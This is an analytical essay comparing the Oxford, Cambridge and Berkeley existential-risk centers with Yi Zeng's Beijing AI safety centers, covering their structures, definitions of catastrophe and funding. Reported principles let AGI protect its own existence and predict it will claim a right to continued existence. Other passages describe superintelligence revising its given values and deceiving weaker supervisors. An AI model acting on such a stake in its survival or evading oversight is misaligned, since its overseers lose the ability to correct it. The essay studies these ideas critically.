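# Beijing's long-term AI centers compared with the existential-risk centers at Cambridge, Oxford and Berkeley

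## The centers being compared

A small number of research centers study how very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could help or harm humanity in the long term, and what people can do about it beforehand. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. A younger group of centers in Beijing works on many of the same questions. Yi Zeng was the founding head of all the Beijing centers. He is a computer scientist who for years was a professor at the Institute of Automation, one of more than a hundred institutes run by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's national organization for research in the natural sciences.

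Both groups are concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Two terms recur in discussions of such risk from AI: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than people across most of them. Building AGI, whose dangers the Beijing centers study, is an official goal of the Chinese government. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, by analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces that goal to a 2017 national plan and concludes from Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022 that the government's intent was genuine.

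Value alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue what people want or what is good for them. Nobody can write down everything a person cares about, so researchers often try to have the system infer it from evidence. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system observes a person's actions and infers the goals behind them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, described this method when CHAI opened.

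FHI, CSER and CHAI are also all university research centers that depend on grants. The host university employs the staff, holds the money and lends its name. Most of the money comes from foundations, donors and research councils, a few years at a time, and many staff contracts last about as long. Such a center can grow quickly when a donor takes an interest, but it can also close within a few years if the grants stop or the university will not renew the contracts. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a different kind of host because it is a permanent state body with its own career posts.

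### Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years, and directed it until it closed on 16 April 2024. On its closing page, FHI described itself as a small, hand-picked group from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, meant to work on the largest questions about human civilization at some remove from ordinary academic pressures. The page gives no headcount, but it lists key papers under eleven subjects, only three of which (AI safety, AI governance and digital minds) are about AI. The rest range from biological risk and human enhancement to moral uncertainty and the search for life elsewhere in the universe. In an earlier announcement, FHI called the Oxford Martin School, which brings together research from across the university, its parent organisation. But the Faculty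 of Philosophy decided whether staff contracts would continue, and in late 2023 it decided they would not, so the faculty was in practice FHI's host.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge dates from 2012. The university's page for donors, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, describes the founders as a philosopher (Huw Price), a scientist (the cosmologist Martin Rees) and a software entrepreneur (Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype). All three believed that existential risks receive far too little scientific study. The center's mission is to study these risks, along with global catastrophes that fall short of extinction, and find ways to reduce them. AI is one part of this work. CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes research on technical safety, on the security and governance of AI, and on how AI could help against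 environmental and biological risks.

*Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, an undated directory entry from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, lists nineteen people, five of them affiliates or visitors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is listed as executive director and Jessica Bland as deputy director, but the number and the names may both have changed. One member leads a project on food security, so the center's interests extend beyond AI. The university still presents CSER as a working center and accepts gifts for it.

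CHAI has a narrower focus. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, launched it in August 2016. On its *About* page, CHAI argues that AI research aims to build machines that achieve objectives, and that in the long run such machines will probably surpass people across a wide range of tasks. It warns that people cannot predict the solutions these machines will find, and that some could do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wants the field to pursue behavior that is "provably beneficial" to people instead of the power to achieve any objective. Because what is beneficial depends on facts about people, the group expects to need the social sciences as well as computer science.

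CHAI's *Our People* page lists ten professors, three staff, and thirteen researchers and research fellows, not counting students. Four of the professors hold their posts at Cornell, Michigan or Princeton, and several run their own laboratories, so CHAI is more of a shared program than an institute with a full-time faculty. These figures are approximate because the page mixes old and newer entries, including one that describes a professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. CHAI's website presents it as active, led by Russell, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director.

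### The Beijing centers

Zeng's technical specialty is brain-inspired AI, whose design copies mechanisms of the brain, such as neurons that communicate by spikes. He ran a laboratory for it at the Institute of Automation. Over roughly the same period, he became the head of five bodies concerned with the ethics, safety or long-term future of AI. Their English names are easy to confuse, and not all of them belong to the institute.

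The Institute of Automation hosts the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (the Ethics Center), according to the center's website. The website of BrainCog, Zeng's brain-inspired AI project, lists him as the center's founding director. The center's stated mission is to ensure that AI develops for the good of humanity and the natural world, by connecting efforts in different countries and cultures. Its three main plans are to compare the many sets of AI ethics principles that organizations around the world have published, to develop platforms that help developers avoid technical and ethical risks, and to build AI models that are safe and behave morally. It has also helped set up a joint center with British partners. Its website doesn't give a founding date or the number of staff, but the emphasis there on support from scholars elsewhere suggests a network with a small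 core.

The institute's other unit is the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Key laboratory" is a status that the city government gives to selected research groups, and superalignment means value alignment for systems more capable than the people who supervise them. According to Beijing Normal University's *Laboratory Profile*, the Institute of Automation leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders. The laboratory has more than fifty researchers from AI, psychology, brain science and other fields. They hope to combine outside supervision, where people or other systems judge what the AI does, with alignment through the AI's internal mechanisms. They also want to develop a "Beijing Approach" to keeping superintelligence under control, and to guide it toward harmonious coexistence with people.

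The laboratory first appeared in public in March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, where the city announced a grouping of seven key laboratories that work on AI safety and governance. Zeng is the founding director. Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established* lists Liu Chao, a professor of psychology, as deputy director. Liu's appointment fits the laboratory's interest in the human mind as a model for safe machines.

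Zeng's earlier center was instead at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which, despite its name, is not part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. BAAI's *About Us* page describes it as a non-profit research institute founded in November 2018, whose founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes. Zeng's center there has at least three English names. It is the Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance in the Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety in the Future of Life Institute's *Yi Zeng*, and the Research Center for AI Ethics and Sustainable Development in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Yi Zeng*. These are very probably one center under changing names or translations, since all three profiles connect it with BAAI and Zeng. The name in the Berggruen profile is almost the same as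 the Ethics Center's, so the two centers are easily confused.

Zeng's work already addressed long-term risk in the early BAAI years. He led the drafting of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), a code for AI research and use released on 25 May that year. One clause calls for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The BAAI center is no longer prominent, and Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* omits it from a list of his posts that includes the newer Beijing bodies.

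One of those newer bodies is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), with Zeng as founding dean. It is separate from the Institute of Automation, and the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. Beijing Normal University, one of its partners, says the institute exists to link research on AI safety with self-regulation by companies and oversight by government. Its task also includes research on the long-term risks of AI. Its Chinese name contains the word for "forward-looking", which the English name leaves out. The institute has invited research teams from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, and has partnerships with several companies. It existed by 26 April 2025, when SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025), a speaker profile for a Singapore conference on AI, listed Zeng as founding dean.

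The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) is the closest to FHI in name and theme, and the hardest of the five to characterize. Zeng is its founding director. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng*, a profile from the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, lists CLAI separately from his posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. PhilPeople's *Yi Zeng*, an entry in a directory of philosophers, places the Ethics Center and the brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation, but not CLAI. The title slide of Zeng's talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* lists CLAI directly above the Academy but does not show how they are related. The most likely reading is that CLAI shares its director with the institute but is not one of its units, although such profiles are weak evidence about legal status.

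No founding date or legal form for CLAI has turned up in Chinese or English sources. It could be a registered non-profit, a project of some other body, or just a name and a website. Its field is clearer from the same slides, in which Zeng linked to an item on CLAI's site about rethinking the "red lines" meant to prevent existential risks from AI, then asked what people should do about AI that can change itself.

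Zeng's affiliations changed during 2026. 彭 and 曾 (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）*, is a conversation about superintelligence between Zeng (曾) and a commentator of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. When it was published on 9 January, Zeng was a researcher at the Institute of Automation and dean of Beijing-AISI. By 4 July, according to 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a news report on a forum in Beijing, he held a chair at Renmin University of China and was still dean of Beijing-AISI. In November, 邢 (2026), *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*, an interview for the news site Guangming Online, again listed the Renmin chair, along with the chairmanship of the World Internet Conference's committee on AI.

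It is unclear whether Zeng has left his post at the Institute of Automation, or who now runs the Ethics Center. If he has left, the institute may have kept the Ethics Center and the key laboratory but lost the person who connected them with other organizations. Beijing-AISI would then be the main base for his AI safety work.

| Center | Dates | Host or supervising body | Head | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
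| FHI | 2005 to 16 April 2024 | University of Oxford, Faculty of Philosophy | Nick Bostrom | Existential risk, AI, biological risk, ethics |
| CSER | Since 2012 | University of Cambridge | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director (undated list) | Existential and global catastrophic risks of many kinds |
| CHAI | Since 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | Value alignment, provably beneficial AI |
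| Zeng's center at BAAI | By 2020; current status unclear | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Yi Zeng | AI ethics |
| Ethics Center | Founding date not found | Institute of Automation | Yi Zeng, founding director; head in late 2026 unclear | AI ethics, safety and governance |
| Key laboratory | Public since March 2025 | Institute of Automation, with two universities | Yi Zeng, founding director; head in late 2026 unclear | AI safety, superalignment |
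| Beijing-AISI | In existence by April 2025 | Supervised by a Beijing city bureau | Yi Zeng, dean as of July 2026 | AI safety and governance, long-term risk |
| CLAI | Founding date not found | Not found | Yi Zeng, founding director | Long-term and existential risks from AI |

### Limits of the comparison

The table's eight rows are not equivalent units, because the Beijing rows describe a cluster around one researcher. When Zeng gives a talk as director of CLAI and professor of the Academy, the work can't sensibly be divided between the two, and counting it once for each would make the Beijing side look bigger than it is. Adding up headcounts may well count some people twice, since the key laboratory's fifty researchers come from three institutions and Beijing-AISI has invited teams from all three. For most purposes, it is safer to treat the Beijing centers as one research program spread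 across several institutions, and to separate them only where the institution matters, as it does for funding and state control.

FHI, CSER and CHAI are separate bodies, each with its own host and director, but they are linked. CHAI lists the other two as partners, and FHI and CSER both helped launch the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a joint venture of four universities including Berkeley. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than it looks. CHAI and FHI, like the centers in Beijing, have also each depended on one person. Five of the seven research fellows CHAI lists work with Russell or have him as their mentor, and FHI had the same director for all of its nineteen years.

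The centers' fields only partly overlap. Much of FHI and CSER's work concerns pandemics, the environment or moral philosophy and has no counterpart in Beijing, so only their work on AI, or on existential risk in general, can be compared. CHAI, as a technical group, is best compared with the key laboratory and Zeng's work on brain-inspired AI, and FHI with CLAI. Beijing-AISI has no real equivalent among the three university centers, because none of them has the job of connecting companies with a government regulator.

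The centers also differ in age. FHI had nineteen years to publish, train people and spread its ideas, and CSER has had fourteen. The key laboratory first appeared in public in March 2025, and Beijing-AISI is also new. If either has produced few results or influenced few people, that may be only because it is young.

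## What each center means by long-term risk

The centers all study possible catastrophes, but they differ over what counts as one. Nick Bostrom, FHI's founder, was concerned with everything that intelligent life might become. CSER also includes collapses from which humanity could recover. CHAI concentrates on one way AI could go wrong, and Zeng on how people and future machines will treat each other.

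### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

The standard definition of existential risk comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He was then in Yale's philosophy department, three years before he founded FHI. The paper sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger, from one person to a local population to all of humanity and its successors. In intensity, a risk is endurable if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and terminal if it would kill them or cripple them irreversibly. Car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

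The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover, however horrible, such as a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers more than the human species. Bostrom expected people to develop into something "posthuman", with abilities far beyond today's, and he counted the loss of that future as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

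He divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but stop them for good from becoming posthuman.
- **Shrieks** lead to a posthuman world that realizes only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers** are slow, irrevocable declines in which a posthuman civilization loses the things people value.

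In this scheme, a badly programmed superintelligence could cause a bang by killing everyone, or a shriek by taking over and running the world according to faulty goals.

Bostrom judges whether something is a risk by what people know at the time. He counted the first atomic bomb test as an existential risk because of some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know it could not have. By that standard, uncertainty about superintelligence is enough to make it a risk.

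The definition also depends on a theory of value. Bostrom acknowledged that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without first deciding what is desirable, a problem he left unsolved. In his example, if a good future has to include as many as possible of the people alive now, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years from now could be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would have died first.

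Bostrom reworded the definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It now referred to "premature" extinction and the potential for "desirable" development, which made the value judgement part of the definition. He also extended the scale of scope to run from one person to all future generations, and the scale of severity to run from imperceptible to crushing.

CLAI's researchers adopted this framework and refined it. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues renamed Bostrom's severity "intensity" and split his scope into involvement, the proportion of humanity affected, and persistency, the time needed to return to normal. An existential risk has the maximum of all three, so Beijing and Oxford hardly differ on the size of an existential catastrophe. The paper then narrows its subject to disasters that AI directly causes.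 This excludes a nuclear war that one country starts because it fears another's progress in AI, since the AI itself takes no action.

### Civilizational collapse at CSER

CSER's first stated aim is to reduce the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse". Both outcomes also appear in CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* and in the University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, an account of the center's influence. None of these statements requires a collapse to be permanent or specifies how much of a civilization must fail to count as a collapse.

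Bostrom worried about collapse mainly because it might be irreversible. Survivors might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. CSER's wording makes collapse a concern whether or not people could rebuild. That suits a center that works not only on AI but also on pandemics and environmental damage, which could do enormous harm with little chance of killing everybody. But it also makes the boundary vaguer, so two researchers could accept CSER's aim and still disagree about whether a particular famine or war falls under it.

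CSER's concern is narrower than Bostrom's in another respect, since it is about humanity, while his covered intelligent life from Earth in any form. Its founders wanted to ensure that "our own species has a long-term future". Martin Rees argued for starting the center on the grounds that this is the first century in 45 million in which one species holds the future of the planet in its hands. The university also lists obligations to future generations among the center's research questions.

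### Machines with the wrong objective

CHAI attributes long-term risk to the unpredictable solutions that machines more capable than people could produce. In its mission statement, it calls this a "problem of control" and warns of "negative and perhaps irreversible outcomes for humans".

In this account, a machine can be dangerous while doing exactly what it was built to do, and without disliking anyone. In an example from Bostrom's 2002 paper, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Zeng has the same worry. Zeng's slides *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, from about the end of 2020, quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

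Because CHAI's statement includes the word "perhaps", it treats great but repairable damage by a machine as the same kind of failure as the end of humanity. CHAI's problem therefore covers many events too small for Bostrom's definition. It leaves out most of what CSER studies, such as natural pandemics, because those risks don't come from a machine with an objective. CHAI counts only outcomes for humans, and the remedy it develops in formal models is to make machines fit people rather than ask people to change for machines.

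### Zeng's human-AI symbiosis

The fullest statement of Zeng's view is *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (Zeng, Lu and Sun, 2023), which CLAI drafted and published. It separates "machine intelligence", which includes nearly all AI today and which it calls lifeless, from AGI and superintelligence, which it describes as alive. The three authors expect people to share a future society with AGI and superintelligence, with humans who have extended their abilities through technology such as brain-computer interfaces, and with "digital humans", which are copies of human minds that run on computers. Animals, plants and artificial versions of each bring the total to at least nine forms of life. The paper calls a society sustainable only if all of them can live together.

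The paper gives no argument for the claim that AGI would be alive. It defines AGI as AI that matches people in every cognitive ability. That definition doesn't imply life, and many philosophers would say it doesn't imply consciousness either. The paper describes consciousness as something for engineers to develop gradually, and says it should make AI safer because a conscious system could base its decisions on real understanding.

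Eleven of the principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to people and five to both. The AI must not harm people or stand by while they come to harm. It must also respect their privacy, obey the law, become at least as empathetic and altruistic as people, and help people become augmented or digital humans if they explicitly need it to. It may protect its own existence if doing so does not endanger others, but a court could decide to end it if the AI broke the law.

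In return, people should not do to AI what they would not want AI to do to them. They should respect its privacy and dignity, avoid prejudice against it, and write new laws for a society with more than one kind of intelligent member. They should also check and verify the minds they create. One principle forbids people to threaten the survival of AGI or superintelligence for their own benefit, unless its existence poses an extreme existential risk to humanity.

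Zeng thinks that people may owe future AI moral consideration, for two reasons. Living things deserve respect as such, and if people cannot live in harmony with other forms of life, they make it more likely that a more intelligent form will be unable to live in harmony with them. However, he puts human safety ahead of AI's privacy, and says people need to respect AI's autonomy only when doing so does not harm humans. None of this applies to current systems, which Zeng and his co-authors regard as tools.

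In later work Zeng put more weight on the need for humans to change. In slides on safety red lines and AGI, Zeng argued that aligning AI with human values is not enough, because those values must themselves adapt to a society that people share with AI. Zeng considered it even harder to align people with the future than to align AI, because human minds evolve slowly, a difficulty that AI able to modify itself does not have. Zeng concluded that the world needs "beneficial human" as well as beneficial AI. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added that AGI and superintelligence will ask for rights, including privacy, dignity and continued existence.

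Zeng presents this as a distinct school of thought. The 2020 slides map visions for AI on a range from human-centered to centered on ecology or the cosmos, and include both Berkeley's human-compatible AI and his own "Harmonious AI". He traces Harmonious AI to Confucian harmony and connects it with the Japanese ideal of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu. Another slide shows AI as tool, partner or enemy, and links the enemy view to most Western countries. That view does not fit CHAI, which wants machines that serve people and does not expect them to be hostile.

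Zeng took the argument to the United Nations on 18 July 2023, when he and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, were the invited experts at the Security Council's first debate on AI. According to the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Zeng gave his "personal view" that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. In the near term, he said, people have no protection against AI that exploits human weaknesses, and such AI would not even know what life and death are. In the long term, he argued, people have not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and finding a solution may take decades. He thought the solution might require people to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

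Much of the speech was about the present. Zeng told the Council that current AI has no real understanding, and that there is no "I" behind a chatbot's "I think". He therefore wanted people to keep control of all weapons that use AI and to make every final decision about nuclear weapons. He also opposed using AI to automate diplomacy, and proposed a Security Council working group on AI for peace and security.

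Zeng's near-term claim is the weaker of the two. AI that exploits human weaknesses could clearly do harm, but he didn't explain how that would lead to extinction. His long-term claim shows how he differs from CHAI. A machine whose objective is the good of humanity needs no other reason to protect people, but Zeng is thinking of a being that can reject its objectives and would protect people only if it found them worth protecting.

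*Superintelligence development* (2026), which China Daily published in English in February, is a more recent statement of Zeng's views. The newspaper's editors describe it as excerpts from his interview with Peng Fei of the *People's Daily*, probably the conversation that appeared in January, so they chose which of his remarks to include. Zeng hoped for superintelligence that is "superaltruistic" and asked what would happen if it turned out "super-malevolent" instead. He warned that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could grow into a catastrophe, which is very close to CHAI's concern. He preferred slower development to the risk of an irreversible mistake.

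### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases show where these conceptions differ. Bostrom discussed repressive world governments directly. Most of the other judgments are inferences from how each center describes its concern, and are marked as such in the table.

| Case | Bostrom | CSER | CHAI | Zeng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out peacefully and benevolent AI succeeds it | Probably not a catastrophe (inferred) | Catastrophe, by its wording | Catastrophe if AI brought it about against people's wishes (inferred) | Catastrophe, unless people live on in digital form (inferred) |
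| A stable world government ends dissent for good | Catastrophe if it wastes most of humanity's potential | Outside its stated aim (inferred) | Depends on whose wishes AI should serve (inferred) | Breaks with his idea of harmony, but no clear verdict (inferred) |
| Nine tenths of people die and the rest recover | Terrible, but not existential | Catastrophe (inferred) | Catastrophe if AI caused it (inferred) | Terrible, but not existential (inferred) |
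| People mistreat conscious AI | Catastrophe only if vast and permanent (inferred) | Outside its stated aim (inferred) | Outside its stated aim (inferred) | A wrong in itself and a cause of catastrophe |

Suppose that people have fewer and fewer children, the last people die content in old age, and kind, capable AI carries on. AI that people built on Earth is Earth-originating intelligent life, so under Bostrom's definition such life has not been annihilated. If the AI goes on to achieve most of what a posthuman civilization could, the potential of such life survives too. The outcome would count as an existential catastrophe if the AI had no experiences and its achievements were therefore worth little, or if a good future had to include the people alive now. Bostrom considered whether everyone might choose to stop reproducing and set this aside as unlikely, but he did not discuss what to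 conclude if AI took their place.

If people stopped having children and humanity died out, this would be human extinction under CSER's wording, however it came about. For CHAI, the cause matters. If people understood the choice and made it freely, no machine would have pursued the wrong objective. If they lost interest in having families because AI was such good company, and nobody foresaw this, it would be a clear example of an unpredicted and irreversible outcome.

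Zeng would very likely call the replacement of humanity by AI a catastrophe, since a symbiotic society needs people in it. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), the version of his Security Council speech that he published himself, mentions the risk of AI "replacing" humankind as well as causing its extinction. The word "replacing" does not appear in the UN record. But the symbiosis principles count digital humans as human, so for Zeng, humanity would not have died out if the last people had copied their minds into computers before they died.

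Bostrom described two ways a permanent world government could be an existential catastrophe. In the first, which he called a crunch, a religious or ecological movement comes to rule the world, uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power, and halts technological progress. In the second, a shriek, an intolerant government reaches the posthuman stage but allows only a small part of the good things that such a world could contain. Both are catastrophes because of the lost potential. A government that silenced its critics and still achieved nearly everything worth achieving would not meet the definition, although someone who thinks freedom is a large part of a desirable future would deny that any government could do this.

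CSER's stated aim does not cover this case, because such a government prevents collapse and does not kill everyone. A CSER researcher who uses Bostrom's definition would still include it. CHAI's position is harder to work out. If the rulers use AI to suppress dissent and it does exactly what they intend, whether it has failed depends on whether "beneficial" means good for its operators or good for people in general. CHAI's mission statement refers only to humans, without specifying which ones.

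Zeng's principles require AI and people to respect each other's autonomy, but they barely address how a government should treat its citizens. His 2020 slides include the slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which is hard to reconcile with forced agreement. But they also describe *wa* as a preference for a harmonious community over personal interests, and a government could use that to justify suppressing dissent. The red-lines paper does not resolve this ambiguity because it covers only catastrophes that AI directly causes.

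Bostrom's definition of existential risk almost directly excludes mass death from which humanity recovers. He wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Zeng and colleagues' three measures give the same result. Intensity and involvement would be close to their maximum, but persistency would not, because the world returns to normal.

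CSER would count the loss of nine tenths of humanity, since it is hard to imagine a civilization losing so many people without collapsing. This case best justifies CSER's broader wording. A definition that treats some seven billion deaths as endurable may help in deciding what matters over millions of years, but it is a poor guide for a government deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics. CHAI's concern again depends on the cause, and would include these deaths if a machine brought them about in pursuit of an unintended objective but not if a virus did.

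Only Zeng directly addresses the mistreatment of conscious AI. Cruelty to a conscious AGI would break several of the principles, including the one against doing to AI what people would not want done to themselves. Zeng and colleagues argue that it would also be dangerous, because the way people treat nature and AI will shape how superintelligence treats people. They add that a failure on either side means failure overall.

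CSER's and CHAI's statements of purpose mention only harm to humans. CHAI's could cover AI suffering indirectly, because many people would not want AI to suffer and a machine that serves people should take account of that. For Bostrom, whether AI suffering is an existential risk depends on its scale and duration. A few decades of cruelty would be endurable, but a permanent civilization built on the suffering of countless digital minds would fall into his category of "shrieks", because it would realize very little of what is desirable.

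### Is symbiosis a safer aim than control?

Zeng's case for symbiosis is partly moral, but he also presents it as the safer course. He does not set the argument out as a list of premises. Put together from the co-alignment paper and the Security Council speech, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence will be too capable for people to supervise. They will be unable to judge its work well enough to correct it, and weaker AI systems that supervise it on their behalf may miss its deceptions.
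2. It will be able and willing to revise the values that people gave it.
3. Values that people impose from outside will therefore fail when they matter most.
4. After that, people will be safe only if superintelligence has reasons of its own to protect them.
5. It is more likely to have such reasons if people build a sense of self and empathy into AI early, treat other forms of life well, and work out shared values together with AI.
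6. Symbiosis is therefore a safer aim than control alone.

CHAI could accept most of the first premise, since it too expects machines whose solutions people cannot predict. The second premise is much more doubtful. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which superintelligence would keep conventional human values, but being able to change its values does not give it a motive to do so. The superintelligence in Bostrom's example sacrifices the solar system for mathematics without questioning that goal. A system that cares only about a certain goal has good reason to keep it, because the goal would probably go unachieved if the system came to want something else. If superintelligence is like this, its initial values are decisive, and CHAI is right to focus on them.

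The fifth premise relies on a hopeful idea about intelligence. According to the 2023 principles, superintelligence will surpass people in every cognitive ability, including social intelligence, so its empathy and altruism will probably far exceed theirs. This conflates understanding what others feel with caring about it. A skilled fraudster can understand people's feelings without caring about them. Zeng and colleagues recognize the problem in the co-alignment paper, where they warn that AI could use its understanding of other minds to deceive and manipulate people. Treating an AI well also gives it a reason to be kind in return only if it values fairness or needs something from people, and a superintelligence might do neither.

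The main objection is that symbiosis assumes the cooperation it is supposed to produce. People can work out shared values with a superintelligence only if it is willing to take part and keep its word. If it is willing, most of the danger has already passed, and if it is not, the principles cannot constrain it. Xia (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University whose position is close to Zeng's, supports part of this objection. Xia also wants humans and machines to live in a symbiosis of values, but warns that values a machine generates for itself could be hostile to people and threaten their existence. Xia proposes instead that each side must benefit the other's survival and recognize the other's values. The machine would have to meet both conditions too, so this proposal still assumes its cooperation.

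Zeng has not answered the objection in this form, but the co-alignment paper contains the beginnings of a reply. Zeng and colleagues concede that there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with people. They claim only that it would have good reasons to do so if both sides had aligned themselves to shared values. They also insist that people should teach AI empathy now, much as they would teach a child, while they can still control it. Bostrom once compared humanity's position under superintelligence to that of gorillas, whose fate depends more on people than on themselves. Zeng and colleagues answer that gorillas could not shape human behavior, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

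The co-alignment paper calls for human oversight and inviolable limits alongside empathy. The earlier red-lines paper explains that both are necessary because pursuing symbiosis depends on trusting advanced AI. Red lines are based on distrust of it, so they should still prevent a catastrophe if the AI's inner morality fails.

This partly answers the objection, because Zeng has a plan for raising a cooperative superintelligence and does not simply assume one. But the plan depends on people having control at the beginning and instilling the right traits before they lose it, which is much the same task CHAI has set itself. The red lines are little help later on, because if people cannot supervise a superintelligence, it is hard to see how they could enforce limits on it.

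The reply also conflicts with the second premise. If superintelligence will revise the values it inherits from people, it might also revise the empathy they taught it. Zeng and colleagues need a reason to think that empathy would survive when other values do not. They suggest that an AI would hold empathy more firmly than rules imposed from outside, because it would have learned empathy through its own experience. That may be true of children, but nobody yet knows whether it would be true of a machine that can rewrite itself.

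## Who pays for the centers

A center's funding can be described by where the money comes from, how much of it comes from one source, and how much outsiders can find out about it. These can vary independently, so a center could get all its money from one foundation and still publish every dollar. A simple measure of concentration is the largest funder's share of all grants of known size. This leaves out what a host university provides itself, such as offices. It can also mislead when donors give through intermediaries, because two listed supporters may be passing on one person's money.

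### FHI before and after 2016

Anders Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from its early years, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He attributes 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 to the Oxford Martin School, 20% to the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% to private donors. The Martin School gave £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014. Amlin gave £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016, and a few individuals gave £760,000. These gifts total about £4.2 million, or less than £400,000 a year. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Nick Bostrom.

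The Martin School is part of the university, but its money for FHI came from private sources. James Martin, the donor it is named after, provided FHI's first funding through the school and argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford. The 60/20/20 split leaves out public money, although FHI received some. A European Union grant funded its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008. Sandberg doesn't give the size of the grant.

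FHI's income rose sharply after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller on the dangers of AI. FHI researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, which Elon Musk had largely funded. The European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decision-making under radical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 grant alone was more than three times the total funding in Sandberg's list for the first eleven years. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

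Smaller sums came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants and lists every grant it recommends. Six of its grants in 2020 and 2021 supported FHI or teams inside it.

| Funder | Amount | In pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2017 and 2018 | £14.9m | £14.9m |
| European Research Council | €2m | £1.45m |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8m | £1.18m |
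| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2020 and 2021 | $1.01m | £0.75m |
| Total | | £18.3m |

The conversions use €1.38 to the pound for the European grants, $1.53 for the Future of Life Institute grants, and $1.35 for 2020 and 2021, all close to market averages at the time. On these figures, Open Philanthropy's share was about 82%, compared with the Martin School's 60% before 2016. A 10% error in the exchange rates would change the result by less than two percentage points.

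Two other choices affect Open Philanthropy's share more. The first is to put the European and Future of Life Institute grants in the later period, because Sandberg's earlier split has no room for them and FHI probably spent most of that money after 2015. Counting only grants from 2017 onward would raise Open Philanthropy's share to 95%. The second is to count the 2018 grant in full, although FHI never spent a large part of it because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to process appointments and later froze hiring. If FHI spent only a quarter of that grant and all of the others, Open Philanthropy's share of FHI's spending would be about 59%, almost exactly the Martin School's old share.

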